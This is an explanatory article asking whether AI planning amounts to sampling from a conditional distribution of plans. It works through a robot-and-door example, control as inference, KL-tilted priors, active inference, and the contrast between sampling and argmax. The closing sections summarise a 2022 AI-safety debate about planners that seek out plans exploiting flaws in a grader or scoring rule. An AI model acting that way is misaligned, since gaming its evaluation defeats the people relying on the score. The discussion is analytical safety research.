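# Whether planning is sampling from a model of plans given goals

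## What it would mean for planning to be sampling

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the textbook form of planning in artificial intelligence as finding a sequence of actions that turns an initial state into a goal state under stated constraints. For decades, programs did this mainly by search: they tried out possible actions in simulation and kept the ones that worked. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are instead trained on a vast body of text to assign probabilities to what comes next. When a user asks for an itinerary or a repair procedure, the program draws an answer at random according to those probabilities. Whether drawing such a sample is planning, or only reproduces the look of plans that other people made, depends on how one defines planning and on how the sampling works.

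### A robot, a key and a door

A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, and an action is something that may change it. *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (Chen, Zenn and colleagues, 2025) defines a classical planning problem by a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that fixes which state each action leads to, a starting state, a set of goal states and a cost for actions. The goal here is a condition on outcomes. In the paper's delivery example, the condition includes a certain package being at the office, and any state that meets the whole condition is a goal state. In other problems, the goal is to raise a score, such as profit. A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing them, meant to achieve the goal from the starting state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

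A robot stands in front of a locked door, with the key on the floor beside it. It has three actions (fetch key, open door, walk) and three steps to get through. Opening does nothing without the key, and walking does nothing while the door is shut. Only one of the 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 possible sequences succeeds: fetch, open, walk. A policy for the same robot would be to fetch if it has no key, open if it has the key and the door is shut, and walk if the door is open.

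Search means generating several candidate actions or plans, evaluating them and using the evaluations to choose among them. For the robot, a program could list all 27 sequences and test each one. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there would be 10²⁰ sequences, so practical planners rely on a heuristic, an estimate of how far a state is from the goal. Chen and colleagues describe one standard method, greedy best-first search. The program keeps a queue of states, removes the one with the lowest estimate and finds every state reachable from it in one action. If one of these is a goal state, the program stops and returns the path to it. Otherwise it adds the new states to the queue and repeats.

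Tree search expands possible futures move by move from a root, which is the starting state, and each action is a branch. In the robot's starting state, opening and walking change nothing, so the program can drop both and follow only the branch where the robot holds the key. From there only opening changes anything, and after that walking reaches the goal. The program has tried at most nine actions, while the full three-step tree has 39 branches. Monte Carlo tree search, the variant used in the Go program AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, can search trees far too big to expand in full. It makes many partial runs down the tree, evaluates the positions where they end, and uses the results to guide later runs.

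Sampling starts instead from a probability distribution, which gives every possibility a number between 0 and 1, with the numbers adding up to 1. To sample is to pick one possibility at random, using those numbers as the chances. The prior over plans is the distribution before anyone has specified a goal. If the robot's prior is flat, each sequence has probability 1/27, or about 3.7 per cent. Conditioning on a fact means removing every possibility that conflicts with it and scaling up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to 1 again. If the fact is "the robot got through the door", 26 sequences drop to zero and the probability of *fetch, open, walk* rises from 1/27 to 1.

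Planning by sampling also requires a way to draw samples from that conditional distribution. The crudest method is to draw sequences from the prior, test each one and keep the first that works. Each try succeeds with probability 1/27, so the robot needs 27 tries on average, and 36 per cent of the time it will still have nothing after 27. (If it never repeated a failed sequence, the average would be 14.) If the prior came from recordings of competent robots and gave the working sequence a probability of one in three, the average would fall to three tries. A goal-conditioned model gives the probability of each plan given the goal, written p(plan | goal) in this literature. If its probabilities are right for this door, the first draw succeeds. The robot ends up with the same plan in each case, but the cases differ in how much of the computation happens at the door and how much happened earlier,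 in training.

### From single tokens to whole sequences

A language model works with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) puts the size of a typical vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens. Given the text so far, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. The program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The user's prompt is the start of the text, which the program leaves fixed. Prompting is therefore a case of conditioning, because the model supplies probabilities for continuations given that the text begins with the prompt.

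Nothing longer than a token ever gets chosen in this loop, and that has bred suspicion. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, report a growing belief that such a model is merely an "improv artist", unable to think a plan through before carrying it out. The usual reply is the chain rule of probability. The probability that two things both happen equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Applied over and over to a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, this gives

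$$p(x_1, \dots, x_T) = p(x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1)\, p(x_3 \mid x_1, x_2) \cdots p(x_T \mid x_1, \dots, x_{T-1}).$$

The left side is the joint distribution, which gives one probability for each complete sequence. The right side contains the next-token probabilities that the model computes. Drawing the first token, then the second given the first, and so on, produces each complete text with exactly the probability on the left. Baptista and colleagues stress that these are exact draws from the distribution over whole continuations of the prompt. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) points out that going left to right is only one of the possible ways to factor the joint distribution.

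Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, show that each distribution over whole responses corresponds to exactly one set of next-token distributions, and vice versa. They connect this result to planning by treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action, which lengthens the text by one token.

Suppose the robot has a fourth step. There are now 81 sequences, and nine of them get the robot through, because it can waste one action and still succeed (assuming it stays put once it is on the far side). Suppose also that a program draws from the distribution given success, one action at a time. Seven of the nine successful sequences begin with fetching, one with opening and one with walking, so the program draws "fetch" first with probability 7/9, compared with 1/3 under the flat prior. If it draws "walk"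 first, it has used its spare step, and the next three draws are fetch, open and walk with certainty. The program never reaches a point where success is impossible, because the probabilities for each action already take every possible future into account.

Counting those futures to get 7/9 takes a minute here. Blondel and colleagues show that, in general, explicitly calculating next-token probabilities from scores for complete sequences takes work that grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. No language model does that calculation. Training on examples can avoid it, because the best possible fit to the examples already has the right next-token probabilities, but a real model only comes near that fit.

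The chain rule also doesn't guarantee that the joint distribution is any good. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that with an error rate of 1 per cent per token, a 200-token answer has a more than 86 per cent chance of containing a mistake. And sampling token by token draws from the joint distribution only if the program uses the model's own probabilities. Operators often lower the temperature setting, which shifts probability towards the most likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, the program always takes the most likely next token, so it is no longer sampling from the joint distribution. Baptista and colleagues note that this doesn't reliably produce the most likely whole sequence either.

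### Three claims

The statement that planning is sampling from a model of plans given goals runs together three claims:

- (a) One can write every planning problem as a conditional distribution over plans.
- (b) Computing a sample from that distribution is what planning procedures do.
- (c) A system that samples from a learned distribution of this kind is thereby planning.

Claim (a) is about description. *Stochastic Planning and Lifted Inference* (2017) traces the idea to John McCarthy, who treated planning as logical deduction, in which a proof that the goal is achievable contains the plan. The probabilistic version fixes the starting state and the goal state and infers the actions in between. Attias (2003) and Levine (2018) are standard references for it. When the goal is a score, *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar* (2021) describes the prevailing treatment, which gives each policy a probability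 proportional to the exponential of its expected total reward.

Uncertain outcomes complicate (a). Suppose the key slips from the robot's gripper half the time, the lock sticks half the time, and the robot has four steps. The best fixed sequences, such as fetch, fetch, open, walk, get it through the door with probability 3/8. A policy that checks the state before each action gets it through with probability 1/2, because it can use the spare step to retry whichever action failed. So the distribution has to cover policies as well as fixed sequences. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) qualify (a) but do not refute it. They accept that planning is inference but argue that, once outcomes are uncertain, it is a distinct type that none of the usual types matches exactly.

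Janner, Du and colleagues (2022), in *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis*, come closest to asserting (b). Their system, Diffuser, learns from recorded trajectories of states and actions. To make a plan, it starts from random noise and removes the noise in stages until a coherent trajectory remains. The goal can be a fixed final state, with the model filling in the rest much as an image model fills in the missing part of a picture, or a reward that guides each stage. They wanted sampling from the model and planning with it to become "nearly identical", and they describe the result as replacing a reinforcement learning problem (learning to act for reward) with a conditional sampling problem. Diffuser generates all the steps of a plan together because, they argue, the first step depends on where the plan must end. By the chain rule, the steps could still be sampled one at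 a time if the model took the goal as an input from the start, as a language model takes its prompt.

The word "nearly" matters because Janner and colleagues define the older problem, trajectory optimisation, as finding the action sequence with the highest total reward, and they call their sampling a probabilistic analogue of it. Someone who thinks planning means finding the best option can accept the analogue and reject (b). Greedy best-first search is also a problem for (b). With four steps allowed, it returns the same successful plan on every run if it breaks ties the same way, whereas a sampler would return each of the nine successful plans equally often. Claim (a) doesn't solve this problem, because sorting a list can also be described as conditioning a random shuffle on its coming out in order, yet no ordinary sorting program works by drawing shuffles.

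The dispute over (c) is mostly about language models. Blondel and colleagues support it, concluding that a next-token model has an inherent ability to look ahead, provided that training finds the right scores. Bachmann and Nagarajan reply to arguments of this sort that the chain rule establishes only expressive power. For any distribution of plans, some next-token predictor matches it, but training is not guaranteed to find that predictor. Their test case is a graph of several paths fanning out from a centre, where the model must write out the path to a named endpoint. During training the model sees the correct path so far, so it can get every node after the first by copying from the list of connections, and it fails to learn how to choose the first node, which is the only choice that requires foresight. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) extends the argument to simpler tasks and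 calls next-token learning myopic. Blondel and colleagues answer that the training objective is sound and that models fail because its optimum is hard to reach.

This dispute leaves (c) open, because it is about whether training yields the right distribution, and (c) is about what follows if it does. Benchmark failures don't settle (c) either. Huang and colleagues cite repeated findings that language models remain brittle on planning tests, but a system can plan without doing so reliably. The more fundamental objections come from people who hold that planning requires search or an explicit goal, and from those who doubt that one component of a system can be credited with planning. The latter doubt resembles John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following rules written in English.

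A tape recording that always plays "fetch, open, walk" samples perfectly from p(plan | through the door) for the three-step robot, but hardly anyone would say that the tape plans. It plays the same three words even if the robot already has the key in its gripper or the goal is for the door to stay shut. Anyone who holds (c) must therefore mean a distribution that covers many starting states and goals, including combinations absent from the training data, and must say whether that coverage is planning or only evidence of it.

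## How a planning problem becomes a problem of inference

Claim (a), that every planning problem can be written as a conditional distribution over plans, is easy to accept when the goal is a yes-or-no condition. For example, a program can condition on the robot getting through the door. A score, such as 40 points for a plan, is harder to handle because conditioning requires an event, and a score isn't one. The standard solution is to invent an event whose probability depends on the score. This works exactly in deterministic worlds, where a given action in a given state always has the same outcome, as in the version of the robot's problem without slips or sticking locks.

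### Success as an invented event

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, starts from a reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ for taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ at step $t$. To this Levine adds an "optimality variable" $\mathcal{O}_t$, which is either 1 or 0, and stipulates that

$$p(\mathcal{O}_t = 1 \mid s_t, a_t) = \exp(r(s_t, a_t)),$$

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. A reward of 0 makes $\mathcal{O}_t = 1$ certain, a reward of −1 gives it probability 0.37, and a reward of minus infinity rules it out. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the rewards must be zero or negative. That is a weak restriction, because one can subtract the largest possible reward from all of them without changing how plans compare.

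The name "optimal" is a little misleading, because an action with reward −1 counts as optimal more than a third of the time, even if a better action was available. One can picture tossing a biased coin after every step, with heads more likely when the reward is higher. Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive models*, instead interpret exp(reward) as the probability that the action was correct, so success means getting heads at every step.

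Let τ stand for a trajectory, the whole sequence of states and actions. The probability of success given τ is the product of the probabilities at each step, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so

$$p(\text{success} \mid \tau) = \exp(r_1) \times \cdots \times \exp(r_T) = \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big).$$

Bayes' rule turns this round. The probability of a trajectory given success equals the probability of success given the trajectory, times the trajectory's prior probability, divided by the overall probability of success. The last of these is the same for every trajectory, which leaves

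$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \propto p(\tau)\, \exp\Big(\sum_t r_t\Big).$$

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the right side must be rescaled to make the probabilities add up to 1. The result is the trajectory posterior, the distribution over trajectories after conditioning on success. Claim (a) holds for scores because any reward function and any prior produce such a posterior.

Suppose the robot has four steps, loses 1 unit of reward for every step it begins on the near side of the door, and receives a reward of minus infinity if it finishes there. Nine sequences get it through. Three of them go straight through and then take any action on the spare step, for a total reward of −3. The other six waste an action before getting through and total −4. If the prior is flat, each fast sequence is e times as probable as each slow one, so the robot goes straight through with probability 3e/(3e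 + 6), or 0.58. This probability would be 1/3 with no penalty and 0.99 with a penalty of 5 per step.

Levine expresses this scaling as a temperature, a number that divides all the rewards. It works like a language model's temperature setting, but it acts on whole trajectories. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability concentrates on the trajectories with the highest reward. If the prior is flat, the most probable trajectory at any temperature is also the one with the highest reward, so a program that finds it is doing conventional planning.

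Levine assumes a flat prior over actions throughout and points out that this loses no generality, because adding the logarithm of a different prior to the reward gives the same posterior as using that prior directly. So one can't tell from the posterior alone whether a plan is probable because it is common under the prior or because its reward is high.

### Working backward from the goal

The posterior gives probabilities for complete trajectories, but the robot needs a first action. The classic way to get one is value iteration. The value of a state is the highest total reward obtainable from it in the steps that remain. At the end, when no steps remain, the values are known. A program then moves back one step at a time, using the rule

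$$V_t(s) = \max_a \big[\, r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s') \,\big],$$

where $s'$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. Each value depends only on the values one step later, so the program never has to list complete sequences.

Inference has a counterpart to these values, the backward message. For each state and each time, it is the probability of success from there on if later actions come from the prior. For the robot with no charge for steps and a flat prior, it is the chance of getting through by acting at random:

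| Steps left | No key | Key, door shut | Door open | Through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/9 | 5/9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/27 | 7/27 | 19/27 | 1 |

Each entry is the average, over the three actions, of the entries they lead to in the row above. For example, with two steps left and the key in its gripper, the robot has a one-in-three chance of opening the door and then a one-in-three chance of walking through it, so the entry is 1/9.

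If the robot has four steps and no key, fetching leads to the entry 7/27, while opening and walking both lead to 1/27. Conditional on success, the probability of fetching first is therefore 7/(7 + 1 + 1) = 7/9, which matches the result of counting all 81 sequences. With 20 steps there are about 3.5 billion sequences but only 80 table entries to fill in, because many sequences lead to the same state. In text generation, the state is everything written so far, so no two sequences share a state and the table would be as long as the list of texts. This is why Blondel and colleagues found that the work of calculating exact next-token probabilities grows exponentially.

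Taking logarithms makes the relation to value iteration plain. Levine writes $V$ for the logarithm of a state's message and $Q$ for the logarithm of the message for a state and an action together. With a prior $p(a \mid s)$ over actions, the backward pass becomes

$$Q_t(s,a) = r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s'), \qquad V_t(s) = \log \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, \exp(Q_t(s,a)).$$

The equation for $Q$ is the bracket from value iteration. The equation for $V$ has a smoothed average where value iteration has a maximum, hence the name soft value iteration. If two equally common actions have $Q$ values of −1 and −2, the maximum is −1 and the soft value is −1.38. Multiplying the rewards by ten gives a maximum of −10 and a soft value of −10.69, which are proportionally much closer. The program samples each action with probability $p(a \mid s)\exp(Q - V)$, so it chooses the better action 73 per cent of the time with the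 original rewards and almost always with the larger ones.

Karwowski and Douglas prove that, in a deterministic world, sampling each action in this way gives exactly the trajectory posterior. Even so, a soft value differs from an ordinary value because it is calculated with later actions drawn from the prior, rather than with the best possible action at every later step.

### The same distribution from an optimisation problem

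It is possible to reach the same formula without inventing an event. Suppose someone has a prior $M$ over plans and a utility $u$ for each plan, and wants a new distribution $P$ that has high expected utility but doesn't stray too far from $M$. The usual measure of straying is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $P$ and $M$ are identical and positive otherwise. If $P$ puts all its weight on a plan that has probability 0.01 under $M$, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. If $P$ gives any weight to a plan that has probability zero under $M$, the divergence is infinite.

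The problem is to maximise expected utility minus KL divergence. Because $u(x)$ is the logarithm of $\exp(u(x))$, the two parts fit into one sum:

$$\sum_x P(x)\,u(x) - \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)} = -\sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{M(x)\exp(u(x))}.$$

Let $Z$ be the sum of $M(x)\exp(u(x))$ over all plans, and let $P^*(x) = M(x)\exp(u(x))/Z$, which is a proper distribution because dividing by $Z$ makes it add up to 1. Substituting it gives

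$$\log Z - \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, P^*).$$

$\log Z$ doesn't depend on $P$, and the divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at $P = P^*$. The best compromise, $P^*$, is therefore the prior times exp(utility), normalized. If the plan is a trajectory and the utility is its total reward, $P^*$ is again the trajectory posterior.

Levine derives the special case with a flat prior, where staying near the prior means staying random. Conditioning on success then maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how spread out the choices are. Levine describes an experiment that rewarded a four-legged robot for speed in any direction. Ordinary reinforcement learning produces a policy that runs in one arbitrary direction, while the policy that also maximises entropy is equally likely to run in any direction.

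An example shows how much the prior matters. A commuter takes the main road on 90 per cent of days, the train on 9 per cent and a back road on 1 per cent. The utilities of these routes are 0, 1 and 3, respectively.

| Plan | Prior | Utility | Prior × exp(utility) | Utilities tripled | Given utility of at least 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.90 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Train | 0.09 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
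| Back road | 0.01 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The fourth column shows the tilted distribution after rescaling. Its expected utility is 0.63 and its divergence from the prior is 0.33, for a net score of 0.30. Keeping the old habits would score 0.12. Always taking the back road would score 3 − 4.6 = −1.6, so by this measure the best plan isn't worth adopting outright. The tilted distribution makes the back road 15 times as probable as it was under the prior, but it is still the least likely of the three plans.

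This happens because a large enough advantage in utility can make up for a lower prior. The main road's prior probability is 90 times the back road's, and the natural logarithm of 90 is about 4.5, so the back road needs 4.5 more units of utility than the main road to become equally probable. Its advantage is only 3 units, but tripling the utilities raises that to 9, which makes the back road far more probable. No finite utility can help a plan whose prior is exactly zero, because zero times any finite number is zero.

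Conditioning on a utility of at least 1 instead eliminates the main road, which the tilted distribution still favours, and leaves the remaining two plans in their prior ratio of nine to one. The back road's extra 2 units of utility make no difference, because both plans meet the threshold. This kind of conditioning is a special case of the general formula, in which every plan that meets the condition has a utility of 0 and every other plan has a utility of minus infinity. So two people who both say that they "condition the prior on a good outcome" may end up with very different plans, depending on whether they treat goodness as a threshold or a score and, if it is a score, on its scale.

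Repeating the tilt can also change the scale. If the commuter takes the tilted distribution as a new prior and tilts it again, each plan's original prior has been multiplied by exp(utility) twice. A third round gives the column with tripled utilities. Karwowski and Douglas study retraining a policy on its own reward-weighted actions, and show that in deterministic worlds this amounts to lowering the temperature. Repetition has no effect when the goal is yes-or-no, because the successful plans already have all the probability.

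The maximisation here ranges over distributions, and one draw from the best distribution needn't be the best plan.

### How the idea developed

Levine traces the connection to Rudolf Kalman, who showed in 1960 that an algorithm for estimating a system's past states from noisy measurements also solves control problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. The correspondence doesn't hold for control problems in general.

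The formulation in Attias (2003), *Planning by Probabilistic Inference*, is the closest to the example of the robot and its door. Attias treated actions as hidden variables with their own prior and computed the posterior over them, conditional on reaching the goal state within a specified number of steps. Planners could then use existing methods for inferring hidden causes from data. The goal was still an event, and someone had to fix the number of steps beforehand.

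*Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems* (Todorov, 2006) added costs to this approach. It starts from "passive dynamics", the probabilities with which a system moves between states when nobody controls it. A controller may change these probabilities, and the cost of each step is the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old, plus a cost for the state. The best controller multiplies each passive probability by exp(−v), where v is the lowest expected cost from the next state onward, and rescales. This is the commuter's calculation applied at every step. It also makes the problem easier to solve. The equations of value iteration are nonlinear because they contain a maximum, or a minimum if one counts costs. In Todorov's version, exp(−v) obeys a linear equation, of the same averaging kind used to fill in the robot's table.

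Todorov tested this on shortest paths through a grid, with a random walk as the passive dynamics and a fixed cost per step. With a cost of 1, the computed path lengths were too large but almost perfectly proportional to the true ones. With a cost of 50, they matched the true lengths exactly after rounding. The random walk acts as a prior, and departing from it adds a penalty that becomes negligible when the cost per step is large enough.

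In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008), Ziebart, Maas and colleagues ran the inference in the other direction, from demonstrations to a utility function that would make a near-optimal policy behave like the demonstrators. They needed a probability for each whole sequence of decisions, and they obtained it from the principle of maximum entropy, which is to assume no more than the evidence requires. So the exponential form can be used both to produce plans from a goal and to recover a goal from plans. In *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012), Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar used a yes-or-no "task variable" with probability exp(−cost), scaled by a constant, which is Levine's optimality variable under another name.

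In the same year, Botvinick and Toussaint's *Planning as inference* proposed the idea as an account of how brains plan. They distinguish two uses of an internal model of actions, outcomes and rewards. An agent can sample possible futures from the model, which they equate with tree search, or it can assume that reward will arrive and infer the actions that make this assumption most plausible. In their scheme, messages run forward from the present state, to find which states the agent is likely to reach, and backward from the reward. The agent combines these messages to update its policy, and repeating the process eventually produces a reward-maximising policy.

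Botvinick and Toussaint cite as support a neural network by Solway and Botvinick, some of whose units responded much like neurons recorded in monkeys choosing between quantities of juice. The resemblance is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out other methods of planning. Botvinick and Toussaint concede that most of the work so far was theoretical and that the field still had to find predictions that distinguish this account from its rivals. They also suggest that sampling could explain why people plan imperfectly, because a brain that can't evaluate every future might estimate the probabilities from a few samples.

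Levine's tutorial combined these ideas and showed which reinforcement learning algorithms follow from them. It also explained that the exact result does not hold when outcomes are uncertain, because simple conditioning then makes plans too optimistic.

### What active inference adds

A parallel tradition called active inference developed in neuroscience, mainly around Karl Friston. It proposes that living things act to keep their observations unsurprising according to their internal model. Taken literally, this would favour sitting in a dark room, unless the model predicts something else. *Active Inference and Intentional Behaviour* (Friston, Salvatori and colleagues, 2023) treats preferred outcomes as prior beliefs. An animal that needs warmth has a model in which it will probably be warm, and it acts to make that prediction come true.

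*On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with Levine's approach in a common notation. In Levine's approach, the robot has an accurate model of keys and doors, and the goal enters separately through the optimality variable. In active inference, the model itself is biased towards observing the far side of the door. The paper shows that the two objectives coincide if the bias goes into the model's likelihood (its link from states to observations) and the agent can see the state directly. The usual form of active inference instead puts the bias into the prior over observations, which adds a term to the objective that rewards expected information gain.

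Suppose the robot thinks the key is equally likely to be in either of two drawers, and it can find out which by reading a label. Reading the label has an expected information gain of log 2, or 0.69 nats. In the active inference formula, that counts as much as 0.69 units of reward. Levine's objective has no term for information gain, and a robot using it explores only by keeping its actions random.

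Conventional planners can also value information. A planner that takes account of what it will know later has reason to read the label whenever doing so raises its chance of getting through the door. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (2024) argues that active inference approximates this ideal policy, and that the information term makes the approximation work. The two policies can still differ. If the label were about a drawer unrelated to the door, the ideal planner would ignore it, but the information term would still favor reading it.

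Friston and colleagues also distinguish planning from pursuing a particular end. They define an agent as planning if it chooses actions based on the sensory consequences it predicts. An "intentional" agent also has a specific end state and works backward from it, penalising any action that leads away from it or into a dead end. In simulations of a maze and of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving discs between pegs, working backward let agents reach distant goals while looking only a few steps ahead.

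Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) show in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that adding the information terms to an ordinary inference problem doesn't by itself produce a planner. The problem also needs the correction of Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, which penalises uncertainty about which action to take. In three grid worlds, agents with both the information terms and the correction did better than agents that lacked either. In the simplest case, where only reward matters, the correction cancels the bonus for randomness and leaves only the maximisation of expected reward. Nuijten and colleagues call only the corrected problem "planning", so by their usage even a perfect sample from the trajectory posterior would be inference but not planning.

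### Many procedures for one distribution

None of this mathematics gives a procedure. A program can extend the robot's method of drawing and testing plans to handle scores. It first subtracts 3 from the commuter's utilities so that none is positive, then keeps each drawn plan with probability exp(utility). This takes about 15 draws per accepted plan. Tripling the utilities raises that to about 97, because nearly all the probability is then on a plan with a prior probability of 1 in 100.

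Backward messages avoid the waste as long as there are few enough states to list. A building with 30 doors, each open or shut, has more than a billion states. *Reinforcement Learning as Iterative and Amortised Inference* (2020) divides the remaining methods by when the computation happens. Iterative methods optimise the posterior afresh for each problem. Amortised methods learn a function that maps a state directly to an action or a value, so most of the computation happens before the problem arises.

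Three different systems could each take the back road 15 per cent of the time: a commuter who imagines journeys and rejects most of them, a program that passes messages back from the destination, and a trained network that answers in one pass. The formula describes their choices equally well, but only the commuter generates and rejects alternatives, and the network may contain nothing that corresponds to a destination.

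## Sampling a likely good plan and picking the best-scoring plan

The commuter with the tilted distribution takes the main road two days in three, while a commuter who always picks the route with the highest utility takes the back road every day. Picking the highest-scoring option is called argmax. *Inference Algorithms* (Fried, 2024) lists argmax and sampling as two separate methods for generating text from a language model.

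The plan that argmax picks depends on the score. Fried's version maximises probability, which selects the main road under the tilted distribution, while maximising utility selects the back road. A sampler takes each of the three routes some of the time. Some people still hold that sampling and argmax are fundamentally the same activity, because the tilted distribution is itself the solution to a maximisation problem.

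### A dispute about two programs

AI safety researchers argued about this online in 2022, after an essay criticized two AI designs for seeking out plans that fool the scoring rule. In the first design, one component proposes plans with the sole aim of getting high scores from another component, the grader. In the second, the system considers all possible plans and picks the one that scores highest on a fixed utility function.

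One critic answered that human brains also choose plans by optimising the output of a grader, and that a generally capable AI would have to do so too. Another participant thought that brains work more like a guided image generator, which combines a model of what is plausible with a judgement of whether the result fits the request. On this view, a brain using the judgement alone would settle on nonsense, or on a plan to make a plan to make a plan. The participant added that sampling from a conditional model and searching for the top score are different pieces of code with different outputs.

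The reply used the KL identity from the previous section, which makes conditional sampling look like argmax with a penalty for departing from the prior. After a private exchange, the sceptic offered a wording that both sides could accept: sampling from the conditional distribution is the same as sampling from whichever distribution best combines closeness to the prior with a high share of successful plans. The sceptic still denied that this made a sampler an argmaxer, because conditioning maximises over distributions, which doesn't imply that a single sample maximises over plans.

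The commuter's numbers support the sceptic. Always taking one route gives a net score equal to that route's utility plus the logarithm of its prior probability, which is −0.11 for the main road, −1.41 for the train and −1.61 for the back road. The best distribution is the tilted one, which mixes the routes and scores 0.30. A commuter who samples from it takes the train on almost one day in five, although the train has neither the highest utility nor the highest probability.

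The difference disappears in two cases. If the gaps in utility are very large, nearly all the probability falls on the best plan, as it did when the commuter's utilities tripled. If the goal is yes-or-no, like the robot's goal of getting through the door, all successful plans tie for the top score, so any sample from the conditional distribution is also a correct answer for argmax. For yes-or-no goals, the two methods behave differently only when the test of success contains mistakes.

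### An essay made of one word

Another participant offered a counterexample to the supposed equivalence. Suppose someone wants GPT-3, an early large language model, to write a 600-token essay praising a company. One method is to sample five essays and keep the one that a sentiment classifier rates most positive. The other is to score every possible essay on a combination of its sentiment and its log probability under GPT-3, then pick the highest-scoring one. The participant expected the first method to produce reasonable essays and the second to produce "good good good good" for 600 tokens. The prediction is plausible, but nobody ran the experiment, and nobody could score every possible essay.

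The answer was that the second method misreads the KL term. The divergence has two parts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, M) = \sum_x P(x)\log P(x) \;-\; \sum_x P(x)\log M(x).$$

The first sum is the negative entropy of $P$, so subtracting the divergence rewards variety. The second sum, with its minus sign, penalizes choosing things that are improbable under the prior. A program that scores essays one at a time applies the penalty but not the reward, because a single essay has no variety. No score for individual essays can therefore replace the KL term, which applies only to a distribution over them.

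Suppose, for example, that each token of a natural 600-token essay has a probability of about 1/10, given the tokens before it. Any particular natural essay then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. Suppose also that the model starts repeating "good" with a probability of only 10⁻²⁰, but then continues with a probability of 0.99 per token. The repetitive essay has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻²³, far higher than that of any natural essay. Yet a sampler would produce it only about once in 40 billion trillion attempts, because there are so many natural essays that together they have almost all the probability. The counterexample's inventor similarly argued that even a perfect model of language might assign the repetitive text a higher probability than any one natural text, if the texts were long enough.

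*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) introduces a practical way to deal with this problem, called conditional beam search. It looks for high-likelihood outputs while conditioning on the output not being degenerate, for example empty or repetitive. The method still searches for a maximum, but only among the outputs that remain after conditioning.

### Why the top score attracts errors

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and its estimates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the plan with the highest estimate will look 3.2 points better than it is. The gap would be 1.5 points with ten plans and 4.9 with a million. The fact that the highest estimate tends to be too high is called the optimiser's curse.

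A plan that falls short of its estimate may still have been a good choice. If every estimate is equally noisy, the plan with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the planner can correct its expectations by moving all the estimates towards the average. Bad choices come from plans whose estimates have unusually large errors. Suppose one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring rule and scores 100 points, while the best plan that doesn't exploit it scores 10. Someone who considers five plans will almost certainly not come across an exploit, but a program that checks every plan will always choose one. With ten possible actions at each of twenty steps, there would be 10¹⁴ such plans to find.

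The 2022 essay illustrates this with a child who aims only to carry out the plans his mother would rate highest. Her crush on the gym teacher raises her rating of any plan that keeps the child near the gym, so he spends more time there and less on his work. As he gets smarter, he finds larger flaws in her judgement. A correction for the curse would have to anticipate such flaws, and a wide enough search will find the ones it missed.

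The essay's defenders pointed out that people don't search this way. They think of perhaps three plans, and most of their effort goes into thinking of sensible ones. A planner that knew about the curse would also avoid search methods likely to turn up misleading plans. One critic replied that choosing the best of the remaining plans is still argmax over a smaller set, and that people talk themselves into cults and crazy ideologies even with so little search. The critic also worried that an AI without argmax would lose to one that used it. How much a smaller set helps depends on how common misleading plans are within it, which the prior determines.

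### How far a prior protects

Under the tilted distribution, the odds of plan $x$ against plan $y$ are

$$\frac{M(x)}{M(y)} \times \exp\big(u(x) - u(y)\big).$$

If a trick has a prior probability of one in a trillion, it must score about 27.6 points more than a plan that was almost certain beforehand to become as likely as that plan. The prior therefore protects strongly against small errors in the score, but not against large ones. The trick that earns 100 points scores 90 more than the best honest plan, which multiplies its odds by about 10³⁹. Some participants in the 2022 dispute hoped that softmax, which chooses options with probabilities proportional to exp(score), would avoid the problems of argmax. One opponent replied that when an option's estimated utility is far higher than the rest, softmax picks it almost every time.

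A threshold limits the damage, because a plan with 100 points then counts for no more than one that barely passes. But the protection still depends on how hard the threshold is to meet. Conditioning on an event with probability ε multiplies the probability of every surviving plan by 1/ε. Suppose plans that fool the test make up one billionth of the prior:

| Honest plans that pass, as a share of the prior | Share of accepted plans that are tricks |
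|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million | 0.1 per cent |
| 1 in a billion | 50 per cent |
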